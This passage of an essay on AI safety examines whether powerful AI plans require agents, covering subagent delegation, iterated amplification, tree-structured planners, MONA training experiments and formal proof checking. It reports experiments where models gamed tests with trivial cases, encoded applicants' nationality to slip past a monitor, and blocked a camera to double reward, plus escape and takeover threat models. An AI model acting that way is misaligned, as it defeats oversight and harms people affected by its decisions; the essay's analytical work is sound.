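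The events after the script runs are harder to believe. The copies have to organise themselves with nobody in charge, and the group has to be far more capable than a single copy. Veedrac describes this without giving much reason to expect it. One critic in the comments on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* wrote that it read "more like a story than an argument". The critic also objected to separating the power of a plan from the agency of whoever carries it out, because people have to think while carrying out plans as well as while making them. Veedrac replied that the model in the story does generate its actions step by step, but that thinking of a good next action is still different from being the agent that takes it. The distinction is fair but makes little practical difference here, because the script repeatedly prompts the model for the next action and then carries it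 out.

Another commenter argued that most highly optimised outputs are harmless. An extremely precise measurement of a piece of wood, for example, is only a number on paper, even if the abilities needed to obtain it are dangerous. Veedrac agreed that the number is safe, because so little about it can vary, but thought that a program optimised to make the measurement could be dangerous. This reply is reasonable, but it weakens Veedrac's claim that "all models are going to kill you with agents", because if some kinds of answer leave no room for an agent, people can ask for those.

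Someone else asked why a text predictor would think of itself as part of a larger mind. Veedrac answered that the queries could include that information. If the model is given a description of a tree of model calls working towards a goal and is asked what the tree should do next, a sensible answer has to take the tree into account, whether or not the model has any sense of itself. This explains why a copy of the model might suggest better coordination, but it doesn't explain why the suggestion would succeed.

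### Delegation in 2026

Scripts like the one in the story have since become commercial products. In 2026 Anthropic added a feature to its coding agent, Claude Code, that lets the AI write a script that starts many copies of the AI, called subagents, and combines their results. One session can run tens to hundreds of them, according to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*. The programmer Jarred Sumner used the feature to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into another programming language. The new version had about 750,000 lines, passed 99.8% of the existing tests, and took eleven days from the first change to the final merge. Hundreds of agents worked in parallel, with two reviewers for each file, and a loop then made fixes until the program built and its tests ran without errors. Soares's argument explains why this plan needed decision-makers. Nobody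 could have listed every fix in advance, but an agent could work out each one when a test failed.

Other developers offer similar systems. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* describes a preview feature in which named agents split up a task, coordinate on a shared message board, and have a verifier check their work. Teknium's *Dynamic Workflow* adapts Anthropic's method for Hermes, an open-source agent, and says the part worth copying is moving the plan out of the model's working memory into a script. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (2026) reports experiments at the software company Cursor in which swarms of agents built a web browser and a database program from scratch. Kalzumeus' *Multiagent coding is the future* (2026) says one hedge fund's internal tool runs from two to more than 100 copies of Claude that can talk to each other.

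Researchers have also built delegation into how models reason. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) gives a model special markers for handing a subproblem to a fresh copy of itself and for returning an answer. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), the copy working on a subproblem sees only its own part of the text and passes only its answer back to the copy that called it.

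In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) tested how much more a model can do when it can write code that calls other models in loops to work through a long text than when it works alone. They gave GPT-5 four tasks, with a smaller model handling most of the subproblems. One task required comparing nearly every pair of entries in a long list, and another involved answering questions about large collections of code.

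| | Comparing pairs of entries | Questions about code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0.1 | 24 |
| With code, but no calls to other models | 43.9 | 58 |
| One level of calls | 58.0 | 62 |
| Two levels | 65.5 | 66 |
| Three levels | 76.0 | 58 |

Delegation helped a great deal with the pairs, which took too much work for a single pass. It made little difference to the questions about code, where most of the improvement came from letting the model use code.

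*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Zhang, 2026) compared single agents with teams at building whole programs and found smaller gains. On randomly chosen tasks, parallel subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at up to 3.8 times the cost. They helped more on hard tasks, partly because single agents stopped checking their work too early. With one model, the single agent got most of that benefit from one added sentence telling it to start by trying out a working example of the program.

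These results don't suggest that a group of copies soon becomes vastly more capable than its members, as the group in Veedrac's story does. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. Agents work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools, with well-defined requests and responses, but have trouble treating each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. The copies in the story would have to overcome this trouble by themselves. But Anthropic warns that quirks which are harmless in one agent might combine into bad results across many, and that could happen without a large increase in ability.

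The Claude Code feature also shows how much of such a plan a reviewer can read. Anthropic distinguishes its ways of running several agents by where the plan is kept, which in a workflow is the script. Depending on the settings, the user may see a list of the planned phases before the run and can open the full script. The script shows how the work will be divided and when it will stop. It can't show what each subagent will decide, and it may not show what the subagents will work on, because it can generate their instructions from earlier results during the run.

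A user who approves the script is approving a way of making decisions, most of which haven't been made yet. Anthropic partly addresses this by checking the subagents' actions as they happen. In one mode, a separate program reviews the actions in place of the user, and it does not treat instructions computed by the script as requests from the user. Approving the plan therefore doesn't authorise everything the plan leads to. But users can skip the approval step for workflows they have saved, and some automated runs never show it.

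### When a plan needs aims of its own

Plans for large changes often contain a decision-maker, but they don't have to. The drawings for Wentworth's fusion generator contain none, yet building it would transform the world. A commenter on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* gave a smaller example. With unlimited computing power, someone could simulate every arrangement of 100 atoms and pick the smallest one that works as a logic gate. No person could have found that design, but it would be too small to contain a decision-maker, so people would still have to decide how to use it.

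The commenter who noted that "build a powerful problem-solver" can replace a very long list of steps also suggested that the hard problems may be exactly those where writing out the list adds the most length. Listing only the steps the problem-solver would actually take requires knowing in advance what it would observe. When the steps depend on surprises, the list needs a branch for each possible observation, which turns it back into the contingency tree. In those cases, a plan without a decision-maker is logically possible but impractical.

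But the decision-maker's aim need not stay fixed. A third commenter observed that people's aims change as they pursue them. Someone who decides to clean the kitchen for five minutes will pursue that goal single-mindedly, but someone who sets out to get a new job may want something quite different by the time they find one. The commenter thought this might be why people do less damage than a simple theory of goal-seeking would predict, because other people keep influencing what they want. The commenter also raised the possibility that an AI produced by training has aims that change in this way, and thought it worth investigating.

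It may be possible for a plan to rely on a decision-maker that people can correct, instead of one that pursues a fixed goal, such as making paperclips until tomorrow, whatever anyone says. But a reviewer couldn't confirm this by reading the plan. The plan could easily include an instruction to consult people and accept their corrections, but whether the decision-maker would follow it depends on how its developers built and trained it.

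## Does building a plan from small approved steps make it safe?

If people can't tell from a plan what its decision-makers will do, they could use decision-makers they already understand and give each one only a small job. A *tree-structured planner* does this by splitting a question into parts, giving each part to a separate worker, and combining the answers into a plan. Workers can split their own parts further, so a question far too big for one person can become thousands of small ones.

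### People who consult copies of themselves

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described an ideal version. A person called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano named this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and proposed it as a precise definition of a person's considered judgement. A buildable version would replace the perfect copies with a program's predictions of what Hugh would say. Christiano noted that this version couldn't be more capable than the program, and he didn't know whether it would be as capable.

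A commenter explained the appeal by describing someone buying a house who is open to hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods that differ in safety, price and much else. One person would take years to look at them all. If the buyer had many copies of themselves, one copy could check a neighbourhood's safety while another checked its prices. Other copies could combine these findings into a verdict on each neighbourhood, and others could compare neighbourhoods two at a time until one was left.

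*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned the idea into a training method called iterated amplification. Developers start with a weak model that answers easy questions roughly as a person would. A person then answers harder questions by splitting them up and passing the parts to copies of the model. The developers train a new model to imitate this team's answers, give the person copies of the new model, and repeat. The method needs no external reward, and it learned complex behaviour efficiently in experiments on algorithmic tasks.

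If the person asks ten sub-questions each time, the model stands in for 11 people after one round, 111 after two and 1,111 after three. But it answers directly, so a reviewer does not get notes from 1,111 people. Those notes never existed in full, because each round of training recorded only one person's questions and a model's replies. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) counted iterated amplification among the main proposals and judged each one partly on inner alignment, or whether a trained system has the aims its training rewarded. A model can imitate trustworthy people throughout its training and still have different aims.

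### Judging the work instead of the result

In *The spectrum* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a research organisation that built AI tools for reasoning, distinguish two ways of supervising a system. Developers can supervise outcomes by adjusting the system until its results score well, or supervise the process by checking that each step is sensible. Engineers had never watched a telescope like the James Webb Space Telescope unfold, but they expected it to work because they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding it. Plans to transform the world are also untried, so the process may be all that anyone can check.

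One example is a system that finds out whether iron supplements would help a particular person. It searches for studies and asks the same questions about each one, such as whether it was a randomised trial and whether its subjects resembled the person asking. It discards the studies that fail, summarises the rest, and broadens the question if none are left. A person can check any of these steps without being able to do the whole review. A business adviser could work similarly if it were trained to imitate decisions that look good to a well-informed supervisor beforehand, rather than trained on whatever turned out to be profitable.

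Dividing a system into parts isn't enough to make it safe if its developers then train all the parts together for results. MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi, has a component that looks like a model of the world. But its developers trained all the components together to win games, so that component may not represent the world in any way a person would recognise.

The strongest form of the argument for safety is that no worker in such a tree knows enough about the project to plot against anyone or gains from how it turns out, and each leaves a record that an ordinary person can read. Christiano thought dangerous behaviour came from "specific optimization pressures". He hoped to combine weak workers in a way that added ability without adding those pressures, though he did not claim that good parts always make a good whole.

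### A tournament of plans

But a tree of workers can search as thoroughly as a single planner, even if there are 1,000 candidate plans and no worker compares more than ten.

| Round | Workers | Plans each worker compares | Plans left | Selection so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 3.3 bits |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6.6 bits |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 bits |

If all the workers rank plans in the same way, the winner is the plan that one judge would have chosen after reading all 1,000, because the best plan wins every comparison. If a plan looks best because something terrible about it is hidden, it wins all three rounds. Each worker can truthfully write "the seventh of these ten was the best", and none of them records that the winner beat 999 others. Three more rounds would select one plan from a million, using 111,111 workers.

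The tree is also subject to the optimizer's curse, although it can reduce the effect. When reviewers' errors vary as much as the plans do, the plan that a single reader rates best out of 1,000 is worth 2.29 on average. If each round's worker judges the plans afresh, the tree's choice is worth about 2.5, which makes the tree a slightly stronger search than the single reader.

This supports Wentworth's view, in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, that the problem is the difficulty of the search, not the AI that makes the decisions. But anyone who can see the shape of this tree can easily work out that it applies ten bits of selection. It also matters where the candidates come from, because a tournament among 1,000 plans by ordinary people can only return a plan that an ordinary person wrote.

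That reassurance is weaker if the tree assembles a plan from parts. With ten options for each of six parts, there are a million possible plans. Six workers who each pick the best option for one part have together picked one of them, which is about 20 bits of selection, and perhaps nobody has ever considered that combination. Choosing the parts separately is guaranteed to find the best plan only if the parts don't affect each other.

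### When every answer is true

Suppose a town asks a tree-structured planner how to cut its water costs, and the planner considers switching to a nearby river. One worker finds that the river would save two million pounds a year. Another confirms that the treated water would meet every legal limit when it left the plant. A third confirms that the town's pipes could carry the flow, and a fourth that the town has the right to use the river. All four are correct, and the worker at the root recommends the switch. But the river water is more corrosive than the old supply, and over the next year it dissolves lead from the pipes inside older houses.

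No worker lied or made a mistake, and an honest observer would have approved each step. One worker studied the water in the plant, and another studied only how much the pipes could carry. No one was asked what the water would do to the pipes. A reader who knew no chemistry wouldn't find the problem by rereading the four answers. An experienced engineer working on the whole question might have thought of it at once, so splitting the question may have removed a safeguard.

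Checking how the parts of a plan interact can catch some harms that checking each part alone would miss, but it can't find a harm to something the plan never mentions. Four parts make only six pairs, one of which is the water and the pipes. A plan with 20 parts has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, which is a lot of work for people but not for a large group of AI workers. Even so, the pipes inside private houses might not be on anyone's list of parts, because the town doesn't own them.

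### Yudkowsky and Christiano

In 2018 Yudkowsky published a list of doubts about Christiano's approach, along with Christiano's replies. He expected agreement on his first point, that a system of well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning. If many kind people ran a computer program by hand, each changing symbols on paper according to rules, their kindness would not affect what the program did, because none of them would know what it was doing. This would hold even if each person could break the rules at will, since none of them could tell when doing so would help.

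Yudkowsky then asked how limited workers could together produce an idea that none of them could understand. His example was Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that requires a solid understanding of calculus. He imagined workers who each live for one day, start out knowing arithmetic and could learn algebra by evening. He didn't see how they could invent the method unless they were carrying out the steps of a larger intelligence without understanding it, in which case their good intentions wouldn't control it. Christiano answered that people should run the experiment. He expected such systems to manage tasks he thought were even harder, but first he wanted to know what Yudkowsky would count as hard.

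Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed on more than this suggests. Yudkowsky worried that the crowd might end up searching for whatever its members would approve, and that a search much more intelligent than they were would come to exploit their weaknesses. Christiano accepted that well-meaning workers can carry out a harmful search and that this would defeat the purpose. He said amplification works only if people can increase ability without such a search, and he thought the real dispute was about how far thinking can be split into pieces. So he didn't argue that small approved steps are enough. The tournament meets his condition only if the plans entering it, and the way workers judge them, are already free of the pressures he wanted to avoid.

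Yudkowsky also objected that while people can test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, it is much harder to test that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to transmit mobile phone signals. If a system imitated a trustworthy person exactly, its output would contain only what that person would have put there. Yudkowsky thought this idea was valuable, but he also thought exact imitation was harder than outperforming the person, just as imitating a past Go master well enough to fool scholars is harder than beating him. A system that could imitate someone exactly would already be very powerful, and people would have to trust it before the scheme could begin.

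Christiano agreed that perfect imitation wasn't plausible. He planned to have a smarter system oversee each weaker one, with some insight into the weaker one's thinking, and to look for situations where a model was especially likely to behave badly. He called both problems hard, and said that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

In an exchange the year before, Christiano had said that the smarter overseer would come from training AIs in small steps. Before anyone trains a safe AI with an IQ of 200, they can train one with an IQ of 199 to help check it, so the gap between the overseer and the new system is always small. Buck Shlegeris, trying to predict Yudkowsky's answer, replied that even the first system in the sequence would have to be a powerful enough learner to develop unwanted aims of its own, and that somebody else would skip the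 sequence and build the final system directly. Christiano thought the first step needed only an AI similar to those that already existed.

Christiano now looks right that the first step is feasible. The recursive language models of 2025 pass parts of a problem to other models and often do better by doing so. His argument also needs good behaviour to survive each step, which this doesn't settle. If each safe system has a 99% chance of producing a safe successor, the chance that all 70 steps in a sequence stay safe is about 49% (0.99⁷⁰).

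### Rewarding foresight

Developers who want small, approvable steps also have to train workers to take them, and ordinary training can undermine the approval. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested an alternative called MONA ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"). The senior author, Rohin Shah, had debated these questions with Yudkowsky in 2021.

Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action partly because of what happens later. The first action gets credit for the rewards at every step (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + ...). Under MONA, it gets credit only for r₁ + a₁, where a₁ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing the results. The agent can still work towards distant goals, but training encourages it to do so only in ways whose value the overseer can foresee.

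In the first experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. An automatic judge checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. After about 500 training steps, the model trained in the ordinary way wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. It scored lower on its own tests but did better on hidden ones, even though both models had received the same feedback. A reviewer who checked only that the tests were correct and that the program passed them would have approved both the trivial tests and the program that didn't sort.

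The problem was harder to see in the second experiment. A model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one using only its rewritten version. The researchers had rigged the data so that an applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. The model got 1 point for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, so its best average score without using nationality was 0.4 (0.7 − 0.3).

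Ordinary training took the model well past that score, while a monitor that penalised references to nationality found almost none. The model had learned to describe an English applicant's finances more gloomily than a Welsh applicant's identical finances, and then to reject the gloomy applications. Read on its own, each summary would have seemed a cautious and fairly sensible account of someone's finances. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the model's score fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and swapping the nationalities made no difference.

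The third experiment used a simple grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera first can push in a second box and get twice the reward. Agents that planned only one step ahead, guided by the overseer's approval, pushed in one box, as intended, while agents that planned further ahead learned to block the camera.

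The protection depends on the overseer judging each step without waiting to see its outcome. In a variant of the loan task, a second model that wasn't being trained made the final decision, and approval depended on how that decision scored. The model in training soon learned to influence the second model through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again.

MONA also does not prevent harm within a single step. In the programming task, a model could still write a program that recognises the expected tests and prints the right answers. If an AI delivers a whole written plan as one answer, the plan is one step, and MONA gives no protection beyond the overseer's ability to judge it. Farquhar and colleagues say designers should make steps no larger than they can evaluate accurately. For a plan nobody understands, those steps might have to be very small.

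Later work has mostly confirmed how much depends on the overseer. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the released results for the grid task, in which agents cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and never after training with MONA and a perfect overseer. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with simple learned ones. With the best of these, the agent still never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with the perfect overseer. These trial runs lasted a few thousand training steps at most, compared with about a million in the original, and an agent that can barely do the task has little opportunity to cheat. *MONA* remains a standard reference. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists it among the methods for dealing with deception by AI agents.

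### The cost in power

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA need not limit an agent to human ability. If the overseer correctly estimates how well an expert would do after each possible action, an agent that always picks the best action will do at least as well as the expert. If the overseer could perfectly estimate the results of the best possible play, the agent would be optimal. But a real overseer can only approve what it understands. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. AlphaGo would probably never have learned that move under MONA. For the systems of early 2025, the researchers recommended better monitoring instead of MONA, because the possible harm didn't yet justify the loss in performance.

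Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, expects the disadvantage to be very large for AI capable of transforming the world. The post examines a similar proposal by Karnofsky, in which an AI thinks in isolation and proposes one step at a time, and people audit some of the proposals. Suppose an AI designing an airplane proposes emailing the bolt supplier to ask at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. This may be an excellent idea, but the auditor can't tell without knowing a lot about the design so far. An AI that cares only about the audit has no reason to prefer this email to any other proposal that looks equally good. So the auditor must be able to pick out the one useful proposal among 1,000 or 1,000,000 similar ones, which means supplying the 10 or 20 bits of selection that the project needs.

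Farquhar and colleagues are more hopeful because judging a plan is usually easier than making one. That is true of a program with good tests, but less clearly so of the email, whose value depends on months of earlier work. Teams of AI workers could help the auditor catch up, although the auditor would then have to trust them too.

Byrnes accepts that the method removes one serious danger. If training never rewards an AI for the real consequences of its actions, an AI that happens to gain money or influence won't learn from the result to seek more. Two other dangers remain. The AI's explanations may gradually turn into manipulation, since it earns approval by persuading the auditor, though Byrnes considers this much less serious than an attempt to escape. The AI may also develop long-term aims of its own. To predict what an auditor will approve, it has to predict what its actions will lead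 to, and it might come to care about those consequences directly. Training would correct this only if the aims led to worse proposals, which might not happen until it was too late.

How much a tree can achieve also depends on how many problems split well. Production lines and competitive markets show that some do, and groups of people regularly accomplish things that individuals can't. Wentworth is sceptical because using this approach to make AI safe would require nearly every sub-problem to split well, and one that doesn't can ruin the whole result. If a project has 50 essential sub-problems and each has an independent 95% chance of splitting well, the chance that all do is about 8%. At 99% each, it is about 61%.

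Competition makes any loss of power harder to accept. Christiano thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom a safety method, because other developers wouldn't use it. Ought conceded that training a whole system for results will almost always improve its score on any single measure, and that systems trained this way had replaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing. Stuhlmüller and Byun still thought things would probably go well if, by the time AI could transform the world, most systems were largely process-based, with small amounts of training on outcomes. The programming experiment is a reason to doubt that, because rewarding the final result corrupted the step before it within about 500 training steps. However, that reward counted ten times as much as the reward for writing good tests, so the experiment doesn't show how much outcome training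 a system can tolerate.

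## Which powerful answers can people check before acting on them?

However a planner is built, someone has to decide whether to act on its plans. In 2022 Yudkowsky published a list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, and in item 30 he claimed that humans can't check any AI output powerful enough to save the world.

Yudkowsky argued that if people already knew how to carry out a pivotal act, they could do it without the AI. So a useful plan must depend on something the AI has worked out and people haven't, if only the fact that these actions lead to this result. People therefore can't work out everything the plan would do from their own knowledge. If they could fully understand an AI's plans in advance, the AI would be much weaker than they are in that field. In another item on the list, he imagined showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century. They wouldn't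 see why the air comes out cold, because the machine depends on laws of physics they don't know.

But people can often check answers they couldn't have worked out themselves. Someone who has forgotten the code to their safe can test a suggested one in seconds. The thirteenth-century reader could build the air conditioner, if they had the parts, and feel the cold air. They still wouldn't know what else the machine does, but they might not know that even if they understood how it works. From about 1930, engineers who understood refrigeration well filled their machines with chlorofluorocarbons, because these gases don't burn and aren't poisonous. Chemists took more than forty years to work out that these gases destroy the ozone layer.

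Reviewers of an AI's plan shouldn't have to foresee every result, since nobody can do that even for a human plan. They only need to rule out disastrous results. Item 30 is most convincing for plans where only the planner has the knowledge to do this.

### Checking and producing

Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He called the claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", arguing that in nearly every field of research and development, checking a result is much easier than producing it. He also rejected the idea that a single act has to save the world, arguing that AI systems could reduce the danger through many contributions, such as speeding up safety research or showing people convincingly what an unsafe system would do. If that is right, reviewers can ask for many modest outputs, each small enough to check, and item 30 matters much less even if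 it is true.

Christiano gave several examples when a reader asked for them. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one. It is easier to confirm that general relativity explains the known observations than to invent it. Someone who receives a quantum computer can run experiments on it, and someone who buys software can use it, ask for explanations and have the programmer write tests. These are good examples, but in most of them the reviewer can do more than read, because they have existing observations or a finished object to try out. A reviewer with an untried plan for transforming the world may have neither.

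Wentworth disagreed in the comments, arguing that much of an expert's skill lies in knowing which questions to ask, so a reviewer without that skill doesn't know what to look for. Someone who hires a programmer may check that the program works and never ask whether anyone else could understand or modify it. Another reader mentioned Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, which mathematicians accepted for eleven years before one of them found the flaw. In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guessed that most of his views on AI would look like Christiano's if he came to believe that checking solutions is generally easy.

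In 2022, Wentworth also gave a counterexample from computer science to the claim that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop. People who make the claim tend to think of equations and passwords, where a proposed answer is easy to test. Wentworth argued that these examples don't support the general claim, because they were picked from problems where checking is easy.

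One commenter replied that a reviewer doesn't have to judge every possible program. A reviewer who asked for a program that stops can reject any whose behaviour is unclear and ask for a clearer one. Most websites do something similar by having visitors write comments in a much smaller language than HTML, the full language of web pages. It is hard to verify that a piece of HTML is harmless, but it is also hard to write anything harmful in the smaller language. This is a good policy when the smaller language is expressive enough for the job. A reviewer who rejects everything unclear will be fairly safe, but may never receive a plan powerful enough to be useful.

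Wentworth thought the real trouble came from opponents. To be sure a program is secure, a reviewer must consider every possible input, while an attacker needs only one that works. He also thought that reviewing academic papers seems easy only because reviewers are allowed to miss mistakes, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one meant a death sentence. The commenter answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers then either. The commenter added that it is very hard to tell whether code has a security hole, but usually easy to confirm a hole once someone has found it. For example, the commenter had looked at entries in a contest for writing innocent-looking programs that do something malicious, and once someone had explained the trick, a layperson could recognise it fairly easily.

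Wentworth wasn't reassured, since people would mostly miss the tricks that nobody could explain to them. The commenter suggested looking for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred, to see how quickly the difficulty grows. That experiment would be more informative than either side's intuition. But a third reader pointed out that people who confirm and fix one flaw after another still can't tell when they have fixed the last one.

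Another commenter observed that how easily people can check an answer depends heavily on the logical form of the question. Someone who knows of a flaw in a plan can prove it exists by pointing to it. The claim that a plan contains no hidden message is harder to check, because it covers every possible way of reading the plan and there may be nothing to point to. It is harder still to find out whether a plan is the first half of a strategy for taking over the world, because that depends on whether the planner would have a good next move whatever people did in response, and another good move after that. The rule that checking is easier than producing is reasonable for claims that a plan has a flaw, but a reviewer needs to know that the plan has no serious flaws before acting on it.

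### Proofs from a source nobody trusts

Mathematics is the clearest case in which people can safely check a powerful answer. In 2021 Yudkowsky gave Ngo a hypothetical example of how the danger might be avoided, in which aliens promise a safe superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem about whole numbers. He thought it might then be possible to save the world with a system that found the proof by memorising a huge number of shallow patterns, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. But he saw no significant overlap between producing such a proof and helping to make AI safe.

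In 2026 AI systems settled several famous problems, and people checked the answers in different ways. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The method makes no random choices, and its running time is proportional to the network's size. They wrote that the main ideas came entirely from an AI model, and that they verified, simplified and clarified those ideas.

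Reviewers had much less work to do in checking the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is about polynomial formulas that send each point to another point. It states that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, other polynomial formulas can always reverse the original ones. By July people had used the AI model Fable to find a counterexample in three dimensions. A reader can check a counterexample of this kind by working out the determinant and confirming that two different points end up in the same place. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that this one is extremely quick to verify, and that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

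Nobody could check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by reading it. The hypothesis dates from 1859, and Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it sets the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The versions in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he didn't publish them.

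A formal proof is a series of steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by one of a few fixed rules. A small program called the *kernel* checks each step and rejects the proof if any of them breaks a rule. If there are ten options at each of 100 steps, a search for the proof may have to consider 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, but the kernel checks only 100 steps. The check doesn't depend on where the steps came from, so they could come from a genius, a lucky guess or a deceptive machine. As with the safe code, the check covers everything the person asking cares about, provided that the kernel works and the statement being proved is the right one.

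Those two conditions take some effort to confirm. Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard posted four questions to ask about a Lean proof. Does the statement written in Lean mean the same thing as the conjecture mathematicians have in mind? Does the code compile? Is that statement what the code actually proves? And does the proof pass only because of a bug in the kernel? *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) sets out these questions. People who develop and use Lean answered all four within a day and published the results as *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

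The formal statement came from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* about twenty months earlier, so nobody had tailored it to fit the proof. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same result. A dishonest prover might have hidden a changed definition or a false assumption in the code's 17 million lines. To guard against that, the community wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two independent programs confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement.

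The remaining worry was that a bug in Lean's kernel could let a false proof through. *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the official kernel once had such a bug, which the developers fixed within four hours of finding it. It also reports that the community exported every step of the Riemann proof into a 61.6-gigabyte file and ran it through several checkers written by different people. One checker took 27 minutes and 42 seconds, and another, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

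*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes con-leche, a proof checker that comes with a formal proof of its own correctness. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people wondered whether a model asked for a difficult proof might look for a bug to exploit instead. Breitner hadn't seen an AI do this without being told to. Still, the worry is a small-scale version of the siren world, because a hard enough search for anything Lean's kernel accepts will eventually find the kernel's mistakes. Lean's developers could respond by having people write dozens of separate checkers and by proving some of them correct, whereas nobody has such a proof for a human reviewer.

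### What a proof checker leaves to people

Someone still has to read the statement being proved. Alpöge announced a proof of the *generalised* Riemann hypothesis, which covers a whole family of functions, but the community's certificate covers only the original hypothesis, as 科学网, a Chinese science news site, pointed out in *AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026). Many experts know how a famous problem should be stated. But if an AI writes the statement as well as the proof, a small error in the statement may let it prove something trivial. Running the check can also be risky, because Lean is a programming language and a file of supposed proofs can contain other instructions. One mathematician who received a 1,076-line AI-written proof first looked through it to make sure it wouldn't delete files on his hard drive, and the whole check took under five minutes.

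The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects to accepting proofs on this basis. It says that no human can claim to understand the proof or be responsible for it, and that no mathematician can confirm with full certainty that it is correct. The objection about certainty is weak, since mathematicians have long relied on human referees, who miss errors more often than several independent checkers would. The objection about understanding is much stronger. As Torres observes, the checks establish that the code proves the statement but do not explain the proof. A mathematician can use a theorem without understanding why it is true, but someone carrying out a long plan often has to adapt it, and can't do that well without knowing why each part is there.

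The checker also can't determine what people will do with a result. For example, an AI could find a fast way to factor very large numbers, along with a flawless proof that it works. Much of the world's encryption depends on factoring being hard, so publishing the method could do enormous damage because the method is correct.

Mathematical proofs show that people can sometimes safely check an answer they couldn't have found, even when it comes from a hostile source. They don't refute item 30, because nobody has named a theorem whose proof would prevent a catastrophe. The obvious candidate is a proof that some powerful AI system is safe, but someone would first have to define "safe" in a formal language. In the burning building example, the user failed to define it even for a single rescue.

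This difficulty arises even with ordinary programs. Suppose a customer asks for a program that sorts lists, along with a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this request, because the customer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Wentworth thinks that writing down exactly what a program should do is usually about as hard as writing the program, and that this is why so few people use formal verification. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) similarly argues that coding agents no longer have difficulty generating complex programs, and that reliably verifying those programs has become the harder problem because any check is only a substitute for what people intended.

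### A question nobody asked

The garage generator in *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* does exactly what the user asked for, so a formal proof that it performs its stated function would be correct but would not reduce the danger.

More tests of the same kind wouldn't have helped. A comment under the story compares a powerful AI to a machine with many levers, switches and dials. People discover that one combination extends an aircraft's flaps, and write it down for others. Nobody notices that the same combination also retracts the landing gear when another switch is in the wrong position and it is between four and five o'clock on a Thursday. Just 20 two-way switches have more than a million possible settings, and there is no reason to expect the dangerous ones to be close to the ones people try.

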